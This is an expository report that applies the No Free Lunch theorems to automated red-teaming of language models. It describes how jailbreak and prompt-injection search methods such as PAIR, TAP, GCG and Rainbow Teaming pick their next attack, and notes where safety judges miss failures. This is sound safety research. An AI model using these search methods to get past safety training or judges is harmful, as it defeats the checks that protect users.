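# No Free Lunch theorems and the choice of search strategy in automated red-teaming

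## Finding model failures as a search problem

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Developers red-team a large language model by looking for inputs that bring out behaviour they want to prevent, such as giving instructions for a crime or revealing a private phone number memorised from the training data. At first people wrote these inputs by hand. In automated red-teaming, a program produces them, usually with the help of a second language model, and a classifier or another model checks the responses. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built an influential early version in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which one model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming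 Instructions* and collected 190 works on automated methods and 38 manual exercises.

All of these methods search for failures by trying inputs, and most use the results to choose what to try next. They therefore fall under a general theory of search, whose best-known result is the No Free Lunch theorems. According to these theorems, every search strategy performs equally well when averaged over all possible arrangements of failures. Yet developers of red-teaming methods report that one method finds far more failures than another. Both can be true only if real failures have some structure that is lost in the average over all arrangements.

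### Inputs, failures and the judge

Suppose a tester can send any of N possible inputs to the model under test, called the *target model*. A *failure* is an input on which the target model behaves in a way the tester has defined as unacceptable. The *failure function* f assigns each input a score. In the simplest case, f(x) = 1 if input x is a failure and 0 otherwise, so the number of failures, n, is the sum of f(x) over all N inputs.

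The tester does not know f and learns one value of it per test. In each test, the tester picks an input, runs the target model on it, and passes the output to a *judge*, the person, program or model that decides whether the output counts as a failure. A *search strategy* is the rule for picking the next input based on the inputs tried so far and their results. Tests take time and money, so the tester has a budget. The tester scores the search by a *performance measure*, such as the number of tests up to the first failure.

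Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the task in nearly these terms: find a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is a response sampled from the target model given P. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, define a method's attack success rate as the average of the judge's 1s and 0s over a list of test cases. (Their N is the length of that list. Here N always counts the inputs that exist, tested or not, which is a vastly larger number.)

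The tester decides what counts as unacceptable, and f changes with that choice. Perez and colleagues mostly looked for offensive replies, but they point out that the judge could also be a few lines of code that check for a social security number. Much of the later work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its safety training should have blocked. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on prompt injection, where an instruction planted in, say, a web page or an email hijacks an AI agent that reads it. *Value Probes* (2026) notes that automated auditing tools have extended the search from harmful content to misaligned behaviour more broadly, including objectives that researchers implant in a model for auditors to find.

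The judge matters as much as the definition. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. The best judge, GPT-4, agreed with the humans 88% of the time. They chose Llama Guard, an open-source safety classifier, because it rarely raised a false alarm (7%), even though it missed 47% of the jailbreaks the humans had identified. A search scored by Llama Guard therefore explores a different f from the one the human panel would have defined, with many of the failures missing.

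Writing f as a fixed function is also a simplification. Language models normally sample their outputs at random, so the same input can produce a failure once and a refusal the next time. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), text prompts that had already succeeded once produced a harmful response in only about 30% of repeat trials at the ordinary sampling setting. Each value of f therefore reflects an *elicitation probability*, the probability that one sampled output for that input shows the unwanted behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this randomness by making the target model always choose its most likely next token, and this section uses the same convention for now.

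### How large the space is

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts exactly 20 tokens long. Any token can stand in any position, so

N = 100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and including all shorter prompts raises the total by about one part in 100,000. Twenty tokens is roughly a sentence, and real prompts can run to many pages, so this total understates the number of possible inputs. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, also searched over strings of 20 adjustable tokens and evaluated about 256,000 candidates per run. In a space of 10¹⁰⁰ inputs, that is about one in 4 × 10⁹⁴.

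The difficulty of the search depends on the ratio n/N and on whether earlier results help the tester choose the next input, not on the size of N alone. If one input in ten were a failure, ten random tries would find at least one about two times in three, whatever N was. If the rate were one in a billion, there would still be 10⁹¹ failures, but a tester drawing inputs uniformly would need about a billion tests to expect to find one.

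In practice, testers narrow the space first. Hardly anyone samples uniformly from all token strings, because nearly all of them are gibberish. *AutoPI* (2026), a method for testing agents against prompt injection, builds its candidates from a catalogue of 132 sub-techniques. These form 8,646 pairs, 374,660 triples, and more than six billion sets of six, so even a small hand-made catalogue soon yields more combinations than any budget can cover. One standard configuration never tests pairs. It allows 529 tests per scenario: an initial attempt, each single sub-technique once, and three further variants of each one that fails.

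Narrowing the search space puts any failure outside it out of reach, and people often do the narrowing, sometimes without much thought. Feffer and colleagues held the attacker and the search method fixed and varied only the written instructions that told the attacker what to look for. Over 22,500 attacks, features of the instructions, such as their length and whether they included examples, predicted the success rate. From here on, N and n refer to the space the tester has chosen to search.

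### Three parts of a search method

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, describes these methods as "searchers" with a *state space*, a *search goal* and a *search operation*. The state space is the set of things the method searches. Most methods search whole prompts, some search only suffixes to attach to a prompt, and *AutoRISE* (2026) searches programs that generate attacks. The goal may be direct (an output that the judge counts as a failure) or a proxy that is easier to measure, such as a response that begins by agreeing to the request. The operation is the step from the current state to the next, such as a rewrite by a language model or the replacement of a token.

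The split is useful partly because published comparisons tend to omit it. When one named method beats another, the two may differ in all three parts, which makes it hard to tell whether the better result came from the search or from the choice of space.

Methods also differ in the feedback they can use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: full knowledge of the target model, including gradients (the direction in which a small change would raise or lower some internal quantity); the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs; and the final text alone. Security researchers call the second and third levels "black-box". The rest of this report uses the stricter definition from search theory, in which *black-box search* learns about the target only from the scores of the inputs it has tried.

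### How each family picks the next input

**Independent sampling** doesn't use earlier results to choose later inputs. Perez and colleagues prompted a language model to list questions one might ask someone, sampled half a million of them, and put them all to the chatbot. The classifier labeled 18,444 of the replies offensive, or 3.7%. This is the failure rate under the question-writing model's own distribution, not n/N. That distribution puts nearly all its weight on fluent questions and practically none on random strings, so even independent sampling makes a strong assumption about where to look.

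**Refinement by an attacker model** adds feedback. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), developed by Chao and colleagues, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model responds, and the judge returns 0 or 1. After a 0, the attacker model writes a new prompt using its conversation history, which now includes the failed prompt, the response and the score. By default, PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel with at most three prompts each, for a maximum of 90 queries. The score stays at 0 until the search succeeds, so it doesn't show which of two failed prompts came closer. The attacker model has to get any guidance from the wording of the responses, so PAIR is not strictly black-box search. With only three prompts per conversation, it is arguably also closer to independent sampling than its name suggests.

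**Tree search** tries several variations of a prompt at each step instead of one. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which builds on PAIR. In each round, an attacker model writes four variations of each surviving prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that have drifted off topic before they reach the target model. The target model answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round, for at most ten rounds. Only a 10 counts as success. Without branching and pruning, TAP reduces to PAIR. TAP relies heavily on the graded score, because keeping the top ten helps only if variations of a prompt that scored 6 tend to do better than variations of a prompt that scored 2.

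**Gradient-guided token search** requires the target model's weights. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, replaces the yes/no goal with a proxy, the loss L(x) = −log p(y* | x), where y* is a fixed opening in which the model agrees to the request. The loss falls as this opening becomes more probable. With 20 positions and 100,000 tokens, there are about two million possible single-token changes, too many to try at every step. GCG therefore uses the gradient to estimate roughly how much each change would lower the loss, and shortlists 256 replacements per position. It then draws 512 candidates at random from the shortlists, computes their exact loss, and moves to the best one. A run takes 500 steps.

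**Evolutionary search** keeps a population of inputs, alters or recombines them, and retains the offspring that score well. *Quality-diversity search* keeps the best input found in each of many categories instead of one overall best. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) tested on problems such as robot design in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It divides the space of user-chosen features into a grid, modifies a randomly chosen stored solution, and stores the result in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to prompts, using a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles and running for 2,000 iterations. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit another cell, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak, and a judge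 compares the responses to the new and current prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues expected this to work because a prompt that succeeds in one category may need only small changes to succeed in another. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) scores each prompt by the judge's probability that the response is unsafe and keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold.

**Reinforcement learning** updates the attacker model's weights to make it more likely to generate inputs similar to those that succeeded. Perez and colleagues raised the rate of offensive replies to over 40% this way, but 78% of the attacker's questions then contained the word "invisible". In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker writes 16 attacks for each unwanted behaviour, a judge marks each as a success or failure, and the update favours attacks that did better than the rest of their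 group. If all 16 fail, the update has no better attacks to favour. GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues trained at OpenAI, searches both during and after training. During training, it plays against a varied set of target models that are themselves learning to resist. Afterwards, it attacks a given target through a limited number of queries, and after a query it may receive the target's full transcript, the probabilities of its tokens and comments from judge models. What it learned from earlier targets serves as a guess about where a new one will fail.

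Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences and found none that was effective against all of them. The right method may not have been developed yet. Alternatively, each strategy may suit some failure functions and not others, in which case a better algorithm would not solve the problem. This raises the question of whether any strategy can be best in general and, if not, what a tester would have to assume about f to prefer one.

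## Why all search strategies tie on average

No search strategy is best when performance is averaged over every possible failure function. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this for optimisation methods of all kinds in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They had programs such as evolutionary algorithms in mind, but their result applies to red-teaming if their "cost function" is read as the failure function f and their "algorithm" as the tester's search strategy.

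### The theorem and its premises

For any two strategies a₁ and a₂, any number of tests m, and any sequence d of m scores,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all possible functions f. P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that strategy a, run for m tests on f, produces exactly the scores d in that order. If the strategy involves no randomness, this probability is either 1 or 0, so the sum simply counts the functions on which the strategy produces d. The count is the same for every strategy.

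The theorem assumes that the inputs and the possible scores are both finite in number, as they always are on a digital computer. It also assumes that repeated tests don't count, so Wolpert and Macready compare strategies by the number of distinct inputs tested. Without that rule, a strategy could do worse than random search just by retesting old inputs. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, points out that any program can avoid repeats by keeping a record of what it has tried.

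The search must also be black-box, with the scores of earlier inputs as its only feedback. This rules out GCG, which uses gradients. The performance measure may depend only on the sequence of scores, as do the number of tests up to the first failure and the number of failures found in 1,000 tests. Running time does not qualify. Finally, the average gives every function equal weight. With N inputs and two possible scores, there are 2ᴺ functions. For a million inputs, that number has about 300,000 digits.

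Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states the theorem in terms of a performance measure. For any two strategies and any value k, the number of functions on which the measure equals k is the same. This is stronger than equal averages. If one strategy finds its first failure within 50 tests on some share of the functions, every other strategy does so on the same share, though usually not on the same functions.

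### Three inputs and eight failure functions

A space of three inputs, A, B and C, is small enough to check by hand. Each input is either a failure (1) or not (0), so there are 2³ = 8 failure functions. One strategy is adaptive. It tests A first, then B if A is a failure or C if not, and then the remaining input. Someone might choose this rule if they believed that A and B tend to fail together. Another strategy ignores the results and always tests C, then B, then A.

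| Inputs that are failures | Order of the adaptive strategy | Its results | Results of the fixed order C, B, A | Tests to first failure, adaptive | Tests to first failure, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, C, B | 000 | 000 | – | – |
| A | A, B, C | 100 | 001 | 1 | 3 |
| B | A, C, B | 001 | 010 | 3 | 2 |
| C | A, C, B | 010 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| A and B | A, B, C | 110 | 011 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | A, B, C | 101 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
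| B and C | A, C, B | 011 | 110 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and C | A, B, C | 111 | 111 | 1 | 1 |

Both columns of results contain each of the eight possible sequences exactly once, in a different order. Any performance measure that depends only on the sequence therefore gives the same eight values for both strategies. The last two columns show this for the number of tests needed to find the first failure. Each strategy needs one test on four functions, two tests on two functions and three tests on one function. The remaining function has no failures.

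The fixed order is faster on three functions and the adaptive strategy on only two, but each saves three tests in total. The fixed order saves one test on each of its three functions, while the adaptive strategy saves two when only A fails and one when A and B fail. So the total savings must be equal, but the number of wins need not be. Wolpert (2020) makes the same qualification in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, where he writes that a strategy loses on "as many" functions as it wins if each win or loss is weighted by its size.

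The table also shows an imbalance that the theorem allows. The adaptive strategy beats the fixed order by two tests on one function and never loses to it by more than one. Wolpert and Macready call this kind of imbalance a head-to-head minimax distinction. They proved that such pairs of strategies exist but could not say how common they are. Wolpert has since speculated that these distinctions might one day justify some widely used rules of thumb, but for now they are a curiosity. The advantage here holds only against the fixed order, and it matters only to a tester who cares more about avoiding a big loss than about the average.

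Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, did the same exercise with four inputs. He listed all 16 yes/no functions and all 24 fixed orders of testing, and counted the tests each order needed to first reach its target score. For the one function in which no input has the target score, he counted all four tests. Every order needed 30 tests in total over the 16 functions. The three-input table also covers orders that adapt to earlier results, which his exercise leaves out.

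### The general argument

The table comes out this way because anyone who knows a strategy and the complete list of N scores it produced can work out the function f. The strategy always starts with the same input, so the first score belongs to that input. That score determines which input the strategy picks second, and the second score belongs to that one. Continuing to the end of the list gives the score of every input, which fully specifies f.

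Two different functions therefore can't produce the same list. There are 2ᴺ functions and 2ᴺ possible lists, so each list comes from exactly one function. Thomas English describes this as a one-to-one correspondence between functions and search results. The correspondence holds for every strategy that never repeats a test.

Real searches stop long before they have tested everything. After m tests, a given sequence of m scores could continue in 2ᴺ⁻ᵐ ways, so exactly 2ᴺ⁻ᵐ functions produce it. This number depends only on N and m, not on the strategy, which proves the theorem when there are two possible scores. In the table, for example, the results begin 0, 1 for two functions under either strategy. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 10, the number is 10ᴺ⁻ᵐ and the argument is the same.

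If its random numbers are fixed in advance, a randomised strategy becomes deterministic and ties with all the others. The randomised strategy is a mixture of these deterministic strategies, so it ties as well. This includes purely random search, and the best-known corollary is that, on this average, no strategy beats picking untested inputs at random. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) gives an informal version, in which a strategy that beats random search on one set of functions must do worse than random search, on average, over all other functions.

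Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* gives an argument that is shorter than the counting proof and makes it easier to see why adapting to the results doesn't help. The argument replaces the target model with an adversary who has not chosen a function in advance. Whenever the tester submits a new input, the adversary picks a score at random and records it, so that a repeated input gets the same score. Once the tester has submitted every input, the recorded scores form a complete function. If there are only two possible scores and the adversary picks between them by tossing a fair coin, each of the 2ᴺ functions is equally likely. The tester could not distinguish this game from one in which somebody drew the function at random beforehand.

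Strategy clearly makes no difference in the adversary's game, because the coin's odds don't depend on how carefully the tester chose the input. The tester learns nothing about B from seeing A fail. Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on the number of tests, and they give the same intuition, that summing over all functions makes past performance irrelevant to future performance.

### How many tests the first failure takes

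In the coin-tossing version, the uniform average makes each input a failure with probability one half, so any strategy would find a failure after about two tests and red-teaming would hardly be necessary. Averaging only over the functions with exactly n failures, for some realistic n, is more informative.

The strategies still tie on average over the functions with exactly n failures. A complete list of results contains one 1 for each failure of f, so under any strategy these functions correspond one-to-one with the lists containing n 1s. The tie depends on the set of functions being closed under permutation, which means that moving the scores around among the inputs always gives another function in the set. In the adversary's version, the adversary replaces the coin with a bag holding n slips marked 1 and N − n slips marked 0. McDermott describes the general form, in which the adversary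 draws each answer from the scores not yet used.

Every arrangement of the n failures within the list of N results is therefore equally likely, whatever the strategy. To find the average position of the first one, add an extra marked place at the start of the list and join the ends to make a circle of N + 1 places. The circle now has n + 1 marked places, namely the n failures and the extra one, and these divide it into n + 1 stretches, each running from just after one marked place up to and including the next. No stretch is longer on average than any other, because all arrangements are equally likely. Their lengths add up to N + 1, so each has an average length of (N + 1)/(n + 1). The first stretch after the extra place ends at the first failure, so

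average number of tests to the first failure = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

Igel and Toussaint give this formula for every black-box strategy that doesn't repeat tests. Reaching the k-th failure means covering k stretches, so

average number of tests to the k-th failure = k(N + 1)/(n + 1).

The formula matches the three-input table. With one failure it gives an average of 4/2 = 2 tests, and both strategies take one, two and three tests on the three such functions. With two failures it gives 4/3, and both take one, one and two. The formula also gives Sroka's total of 30 if n now counts the inputs with his target score. Four functions have one such input and average 5/2 tests, six have two and average 5/3, four have three and average 5/4, and one has four and takes a single test. These groups contribute 10, 10, 5 and 1 tests to the total, and the function with no such input adds the remaining 4.

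For a larger example, take N = 999,999 inputs, of which n = 99 are failures. The first failure takes

(999,999 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 1,000,000/100 = 10,000 tests

on average. The tenth takes 100,000, and finding all 99 takes 990,000, or nearly the whole space. A tester who drew inputs at random and allowed repeats would need N/n, or about 10,101 tests, for the first failure. Keeping a record of past tests therefore saves about 1%, and on this average nothing else a black-box tester does can save any more.

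Individual searches vary a lot around the average. In this example, the chance of finding nothing in the first 10,000 tests is about 37%, while half of all searches find their first failure within roughly 7,000 tests. Every strategy has this same spread, because strategies tie on the whole distribution as well as the mean.

Wolpert and Macready suggest using random search's performance on the function at hand as a benchmark that any other method should beat. For red-teaming, that benchmark would be (N + 1)/(n + 1) tests. A tester rarely knows n, but can estimate n/N by sampling uniformly from the chosen space, provided failures are common enough to turn up. A method that reliably needs far fewer tests than the benchmark must be well matched to the function. A single fast run is weak evidence of such a match because luck plays a large part in any one run.

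### Climbing and descending

The theorem is hardest to believe when one of the strategies looks designed to fail. Suppose the judge scores responses from 1 to 10 and the tester is looking for a 10. A *hill-climbing* search tests the neighbours of the current input (prompts that differ by one word, say), moves to the neighbour with the highest score, and repeats. A *hill-descending* search moves to the neighbour with the lowest score instead. Wolpert and Macready report at the start of their paper that hill-climbing does no better than hill-descending at finding high scores when averaged over all functions, contrary to the natural expectation that it usually wins. In 2020, Wolpert reversed the goal and compared two searches for low values, one moving downhill and the other uphill. The downhill search again loses on as many functions as it wins, weighted by the size of each win or loss.

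Suppose one neighbour has scored 6 and another 2. The hill-climber then tests inputs near the 6, while the hill-descender tests inputs near the 2. Among all the functions that agree with the results so far, exactly one in ten gives a score of 10 to any particular untested input, whether it is near the 6 or the 2. The 6 would help the search only if high scores tended to lie near other high scores, and in the full set of functions they don't.

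By the same reasoning, TAP, which keeps its ten best prompts after each round, would tie with a reversed version that kept the ten worst, as long as both learned from scores alone. The same applies to choosing between methods. Suppose one tester tries two methods for a while and then continues with the one that has found more failures, while another continues with the one that has found fewer. The two testers also tie, because each is following a single longer strategy. Wolpert makes a parallel point about machine learning, where researchers commonly choose the model that is most accurate on data held back from training. Averaged over all problems, choosing the model that is least accurate on that data works just as well.

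Wolpert doesn't suggest that anyone should do this, and finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would. He concludes that someone who prefers hill-climbing has no formal justification for it until they argue that the functions they are likely to meet are ones on which it does well.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem averages uniformly over all failure functions to separate the effect of a strategy from the effect of the problems it is applied to. This doesn't imply that all failure functions are equally likely in practice. Wolpert writes that the theorems should "in no sense" be taken as advocating a uniform distribution, and "No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization" (1997) already took it as certain that practitioners' problems don't follow one.

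Some researchers conclude from this that the theorem hardly matters. McDermott cites Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, who calls it a myth with little practical implication, since nobody needs to optimise functions that look like white noise. Wolpert and Macready's answer to this kind of objection is that knowing real functions have *some* structure doesn't help in choosing a strategy, because different structures favour different strategies. Wolpert supports this with a second theorem, which shows that the strategies also tie when he averages over all possible probability distributions on functions instead of over the functions themselves.

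McDermott replies that a strategy can suit real problems even if no one has explained why. Researchers keep the methods that work and drop those that don't, and over the years this may have produced general-purpose methods that suit most problems people care about. The theorem allows one method to beat random search on every problem people care about. Informally, he divides functions into those whose structure leads a search toward good solutions, those whose structure leads it away from them, and those with no usable structure, which vastly outnumber the rest. A method's better-than-random results on real problems could be offset entirely by worse-than-random results on functions that no real system has.

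In red-teaming, both have a point. McDermott's argument explains how a method can keep finding failures that random search would miss, and a tester who has a list of failures doesn't need a theory of why the search worked. But a tester whose search has found nothing needs some reason to think the strategy would have found failures before treating the result as evidence that they are rare. Wolpert says this justification is missing.

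The theorem also applies to one fixed space at a time. McDermott lists several misreadings that come from forgetting this, such as the idea that a strategy that does well on problems of one size must do badly on another. Success with 20-token prompts implies nothing about 40-token prompts. He also objects to researchers who find that different methods do best on different problems and present this as confirmation of the theorem, because a few dozen problems are far too small a sample of all functions. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that no attack method worked against every target is therefore not evidence for the theorem, although people tend to cite the theorem for such results.

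Two methods that search different spaces can sometimes be compared within a larger space that contains both. McDermott considers this approach but sets it aside because the methods don't run on the larger space. For prompts, though, the larger space is easy to define as the set of all token strings up to some length. A method that tries only fluent questions is a strategy on that space that starts with the fluent strings. Averaged over every failure function on all token strings, starting with fluent questions is no better than starting with gibberish.

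## The exact condition for a tie and how a prior breaks it

Search strategies tie on average over all 2ᴺ failure functions and over the smaller set of functions with exactly n failures, but not over every set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out in 2001 exactly which sets produce a tie, and other researchers soon extended the result to functions that are not equally likely. A tester can use the extended result to check whether a belief about the target model gives any reason to prefer one strategy to another.

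### Sets that are closed under permutation

A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if, for every f in the set and every reordering π of the inputs, the set also contains the function f(π(x)). Schumacher and colleagues proved that, when all functions in a set are equally likely, strategies tie on every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

Igel and Toussaint (2004) illustrate this in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* with the 16 functions that assign one of two scores to each of four inputs. The four functions with exactly one failure form a closed set. Adding the function with no failures keeps the set closed, because rearranging its scores leaves it unchanged. If we instead add one function with two failures, the set is no longer closed, because there are six ways to place two failures among four inputs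 and the other five are missing.

A *block* is the set of all functions that have the same count of each score. Rearranging a function's scores can produce any other function in its block but none outside it, so every closed set contains each block completely or not at all. With a yes/no judge there are N + 1 blocks, one for each number of failures from 0 to N.

A closed set produces a tie. Strategies tie within each block, just as they do over the functions with exactly n failures, and combining tied blocks gives another tie.

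For the converse, suppose a set contains a function f but lacks g, which has the same scores in different places. One fixed order of testing gives a complete list of results L on f, and another fixed order gives the same list on g. Consider an artificial performance measure that awards 1 for L and 0 for every other list. The first order earns a point on f. The second could earn a point only on g, which isn't in the set, so their totals are 1 and 0 and they don't tie.

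### Beliefs that leave the tie in place

Testers rarely think that all the functions in a set are equally likely. Their beliefs before testing amount to a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure functions. Igel and Toussaint proved that strategies tie under a prior p if and only if p is *block-uniform*, meaning that p(f) = p(g) whenever f and g belong to the same block. Thomas English proved this independently, as did Streeter (2003) in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result*.

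The proof is almost the same. If every function in a block has the same probability, the tie within that block still holds. In the converse, the two orders of testing now score p(f) and p(g) on the artificial measure instead of 1 and 0, so they tie only if those probabilities are equal. Sroka still states the condition as uniform sampling from a closed set, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

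Since different blocks can have different probabilities, beliefs about the *number* of failures never break the tie. Wolpert and Macready had already noted one case in 1997, where scores are independent and have the same odds at every input. If each input is a failure with probability r, any function with n failures among N inputs has probability rⁿ(1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, which depends only on n. A tester who sets r at one in a billion believes that failures are very rare but still has no reason to prefer one strategy over another.

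The scores don't have to be independent either. In an extreme example from *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum*, every input has the same score. One test reveals the whole function, but the strategies still tie because any first test is as good as any other. In a milder example, a tester thinks the target is equally likely to be weak, with half of all inputs failing at random, or strong, with 1% failing at random. At first, each input has a 25.5% chance of being a failure. If the first test finds one, the probability that the target is weak rises to 98%, and the chance for every untested input rises to 49%. The result could affect whether the tester continues, but it doesn't help them choose the next input.

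Streeter turned this observation into a second form of the condition. Strategies tie if and only if, whatever the results so far, all untested inputs have the same probability of getting any given score. This version is probably the easiest to apply, because testers have opinions about how untested inputs will score.

Streeter drew two consequences for genetic algorithms, which search by mutating and recombining strings. Under a block-uniform prior, two strings that share 98% of their content should differ in score by as much, on average, as two strings that share 2%. He also imagined sampling 1,000 strings from each of two families, with average scores of 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. Someone with a block-uniform prior would have to treat the gap as an extreme coincidence and expect untested strings from both families to do equally well. Similarly, a red-teamer with this prior who saw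 700 of 1,000 prompts in one style fail, against 300 of 1,000 in another, would have no preference between the styles for the next test. Almost all testers would have a preference, so they don't have a block-uniform prior.

### Two failures in a row of three

Suppose three inputs A, B and C are arranged in a row, and the tester knows that exactly two of them are failures. The failures may be A and B, B and C, or A and C. A search needs a second test only if it starts with the one harmless input. The average number of tests to the first failure is therefore 1 plus the probability that the first input tested is harmless.

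| Input tested first | All three placements equally likely | Failures always adjacent | Failures always apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (B) | 4/3 | 1 | 2 |
| An end (A or C) | 4/3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Random choice | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

If all three placements are equally likely, each input is harmless one time in three and every strategy needs 4/3 tests on average. If the failures are always adjacent, with the two adjacent pairs equally likely, the middle input always fails, so starting there takes one test, while starting at an end takes 1.5 on average. If the failures are always apart, the middle input is the harmless one, so starting at an end is faster.

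Both patterns are about as strong as a pattern can be, but a tester who knows only that there is *some* pattern can't tell where to start. Guessing the wrong pattern is worse than choosing at random. A tester who expects the failures to be apart will start at an end, and if the failures are adjacent, the search will take 1.5 tests on average, compared with 4/3 for a random choice.

The tester may also be unsure which pattern holds. Let q be the probability that the failures are adjacent, again split equally between the two adjacent pairs. Starting in the middle takes 2 − q tests on average, and starting at an end takes 1 + q/2. These are equal only when q = 2/3, where all three placements are equally likely. Above 2/3 the middle is the better start, and below it an end is. So a tester who thinks the failures are 60% likely to be adjacent should still start at an end, because that 60% is split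 between two placements while the remaining 40% belongs to one.

### How much a broken tie is worth

Streeter proved that if a prior isn't block-uniform, some strategy does better than another on some performance measure. He acknowledges that this doesn't show that any strategy beats random search, or that the measure is one people would use. The proof relies on an artificial measure that people wouldn't use.

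When the judge gives only two scores, all strategies have the same average number of tests to the first failure only if the prior is block-uniform. Until the first failure, every result is 0, so a strategy has nothing to adapt to and follows a fixed order. Its average number of tests is 1, plus the probability that the first input is harmless, plus the probability that the first two are both harmless, and so on. (A function with no failures counts as N tests.) Swapping the inputs in positions k and k + 1 changes only one term of this sum, the probability that the first k inputs are all harmless. If every order has the same average, this probability must be the same for any k inputs. Together, these probabilities determine the whole prior, so it must be block-uniform.

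Any prior that isn't block-uniform therefore makes some orders faster than others at finding the first failure, a measure testers care about. Random search's average is the mean over all orders, so at least one order must beat it and at least one must do worse.

The advantage can be tiny, though. Suppose a prior is a mixture, with 99% of its weight on a block-uniform prior and 1% on a highly structured one. Strategies tie under the block-uniform part, so their chances of finding a failure within a given budget can differ by at most one percentage point. A tester who is nearly certain that failures are located at random can't gain much from a clever search, even if the remaining belief is very specific.

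### The inner-product formula

Wolpert states the match between a strategy and a prior in general form. For a strategy a that runs for m tests, the probability of reaching a performance value φ is

P(φ | a, m) = Σ P(f) D(f),

where the sum runs over all possible functions. P(f) is the prior probability of f, and D(f) is the probability that the strategy reaches φ on f within its m tests. For a deterministic strategy, D(f) is 1 or 0. A sum of this kind, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results, is called an inner product. One list describes the strategy and contains nothing about the world, while the other describes the world and contains nothing about the strategy.

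In the example with three inputs, let φ stand for finding a failure on the first test, and list the functions in the order "A and B", "B and C", "A and C". Starting in the middle gives (1, 1, 0), and starting with A gives (1, 0, 1). If the failures are always adjacent, the prior is (½, ½, 0), and its inner products with these lists are 1 for the middle and ½ for A. If they are always apart, the prior is (0, 0, 1), and the inner products are 0 and 1. If the prior is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), both strategies get ⅔.

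The two strategy lists contain the same number of 1s, in different places. Wolpert and Macready treat each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per function, and the uniform prior as the diagonal of that space. For any given result, the arrows of all deterministic strategies have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, so they all fit the uniform prior equally well. The arrows point in different directions, and a strategy does well when its arrow points close to the direction of the actual prior.

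Every red-teaming method has such a list, whether or not its designers thought about priors. TAP's 1s, for example, should fall mostly on functions where variations of a high-scoring prompt also score high. Wolpert says that, strictly speaking, a designer should write down a prior and a performance measure and then solve for the best strategy, but in practice designers rely on informal arguments. Wolpert and Macready concede that even finding a plausible prior is often difficult, and nobody could write out a list with one entry per function for the space of 20-token prompts. The formula is more useful for testing an argument for a method, since the argument can support the method only if it includes a claim about P(f).

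### Do real problems ever meet the condition?

The exact condition started a dispute about whether the theorem matters in practice. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the closed sets. With three inputs and two scores, there are 8 functions, which form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets. A closed set is a union of whole blocks, and there are four blocks, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of these sets are closed. With ten inputs and two scores, there are 1,024 functions and 11 blocks, so 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 sets are closed out of 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1, a number with 309 digits. They concluded that if the set of functions someone cares about is drawn at random, the theorem almost certainly doesn't apply to it. The result is even stronger for priors, since a randomly drawn prior is block-uniform with probability zero.

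Whitley and Watson, in *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, object that the same count would rule out every set, including any set of real applications, because each particular set is vanishingly improbable. McDermott agrees, although he thinks the theorem has little practical relevance. Real problem sets are not drawn at random. Rowe, Vose and Wright, in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, complain more generally that the literature conflates the theorem, a statement about symmetry, with its applications.

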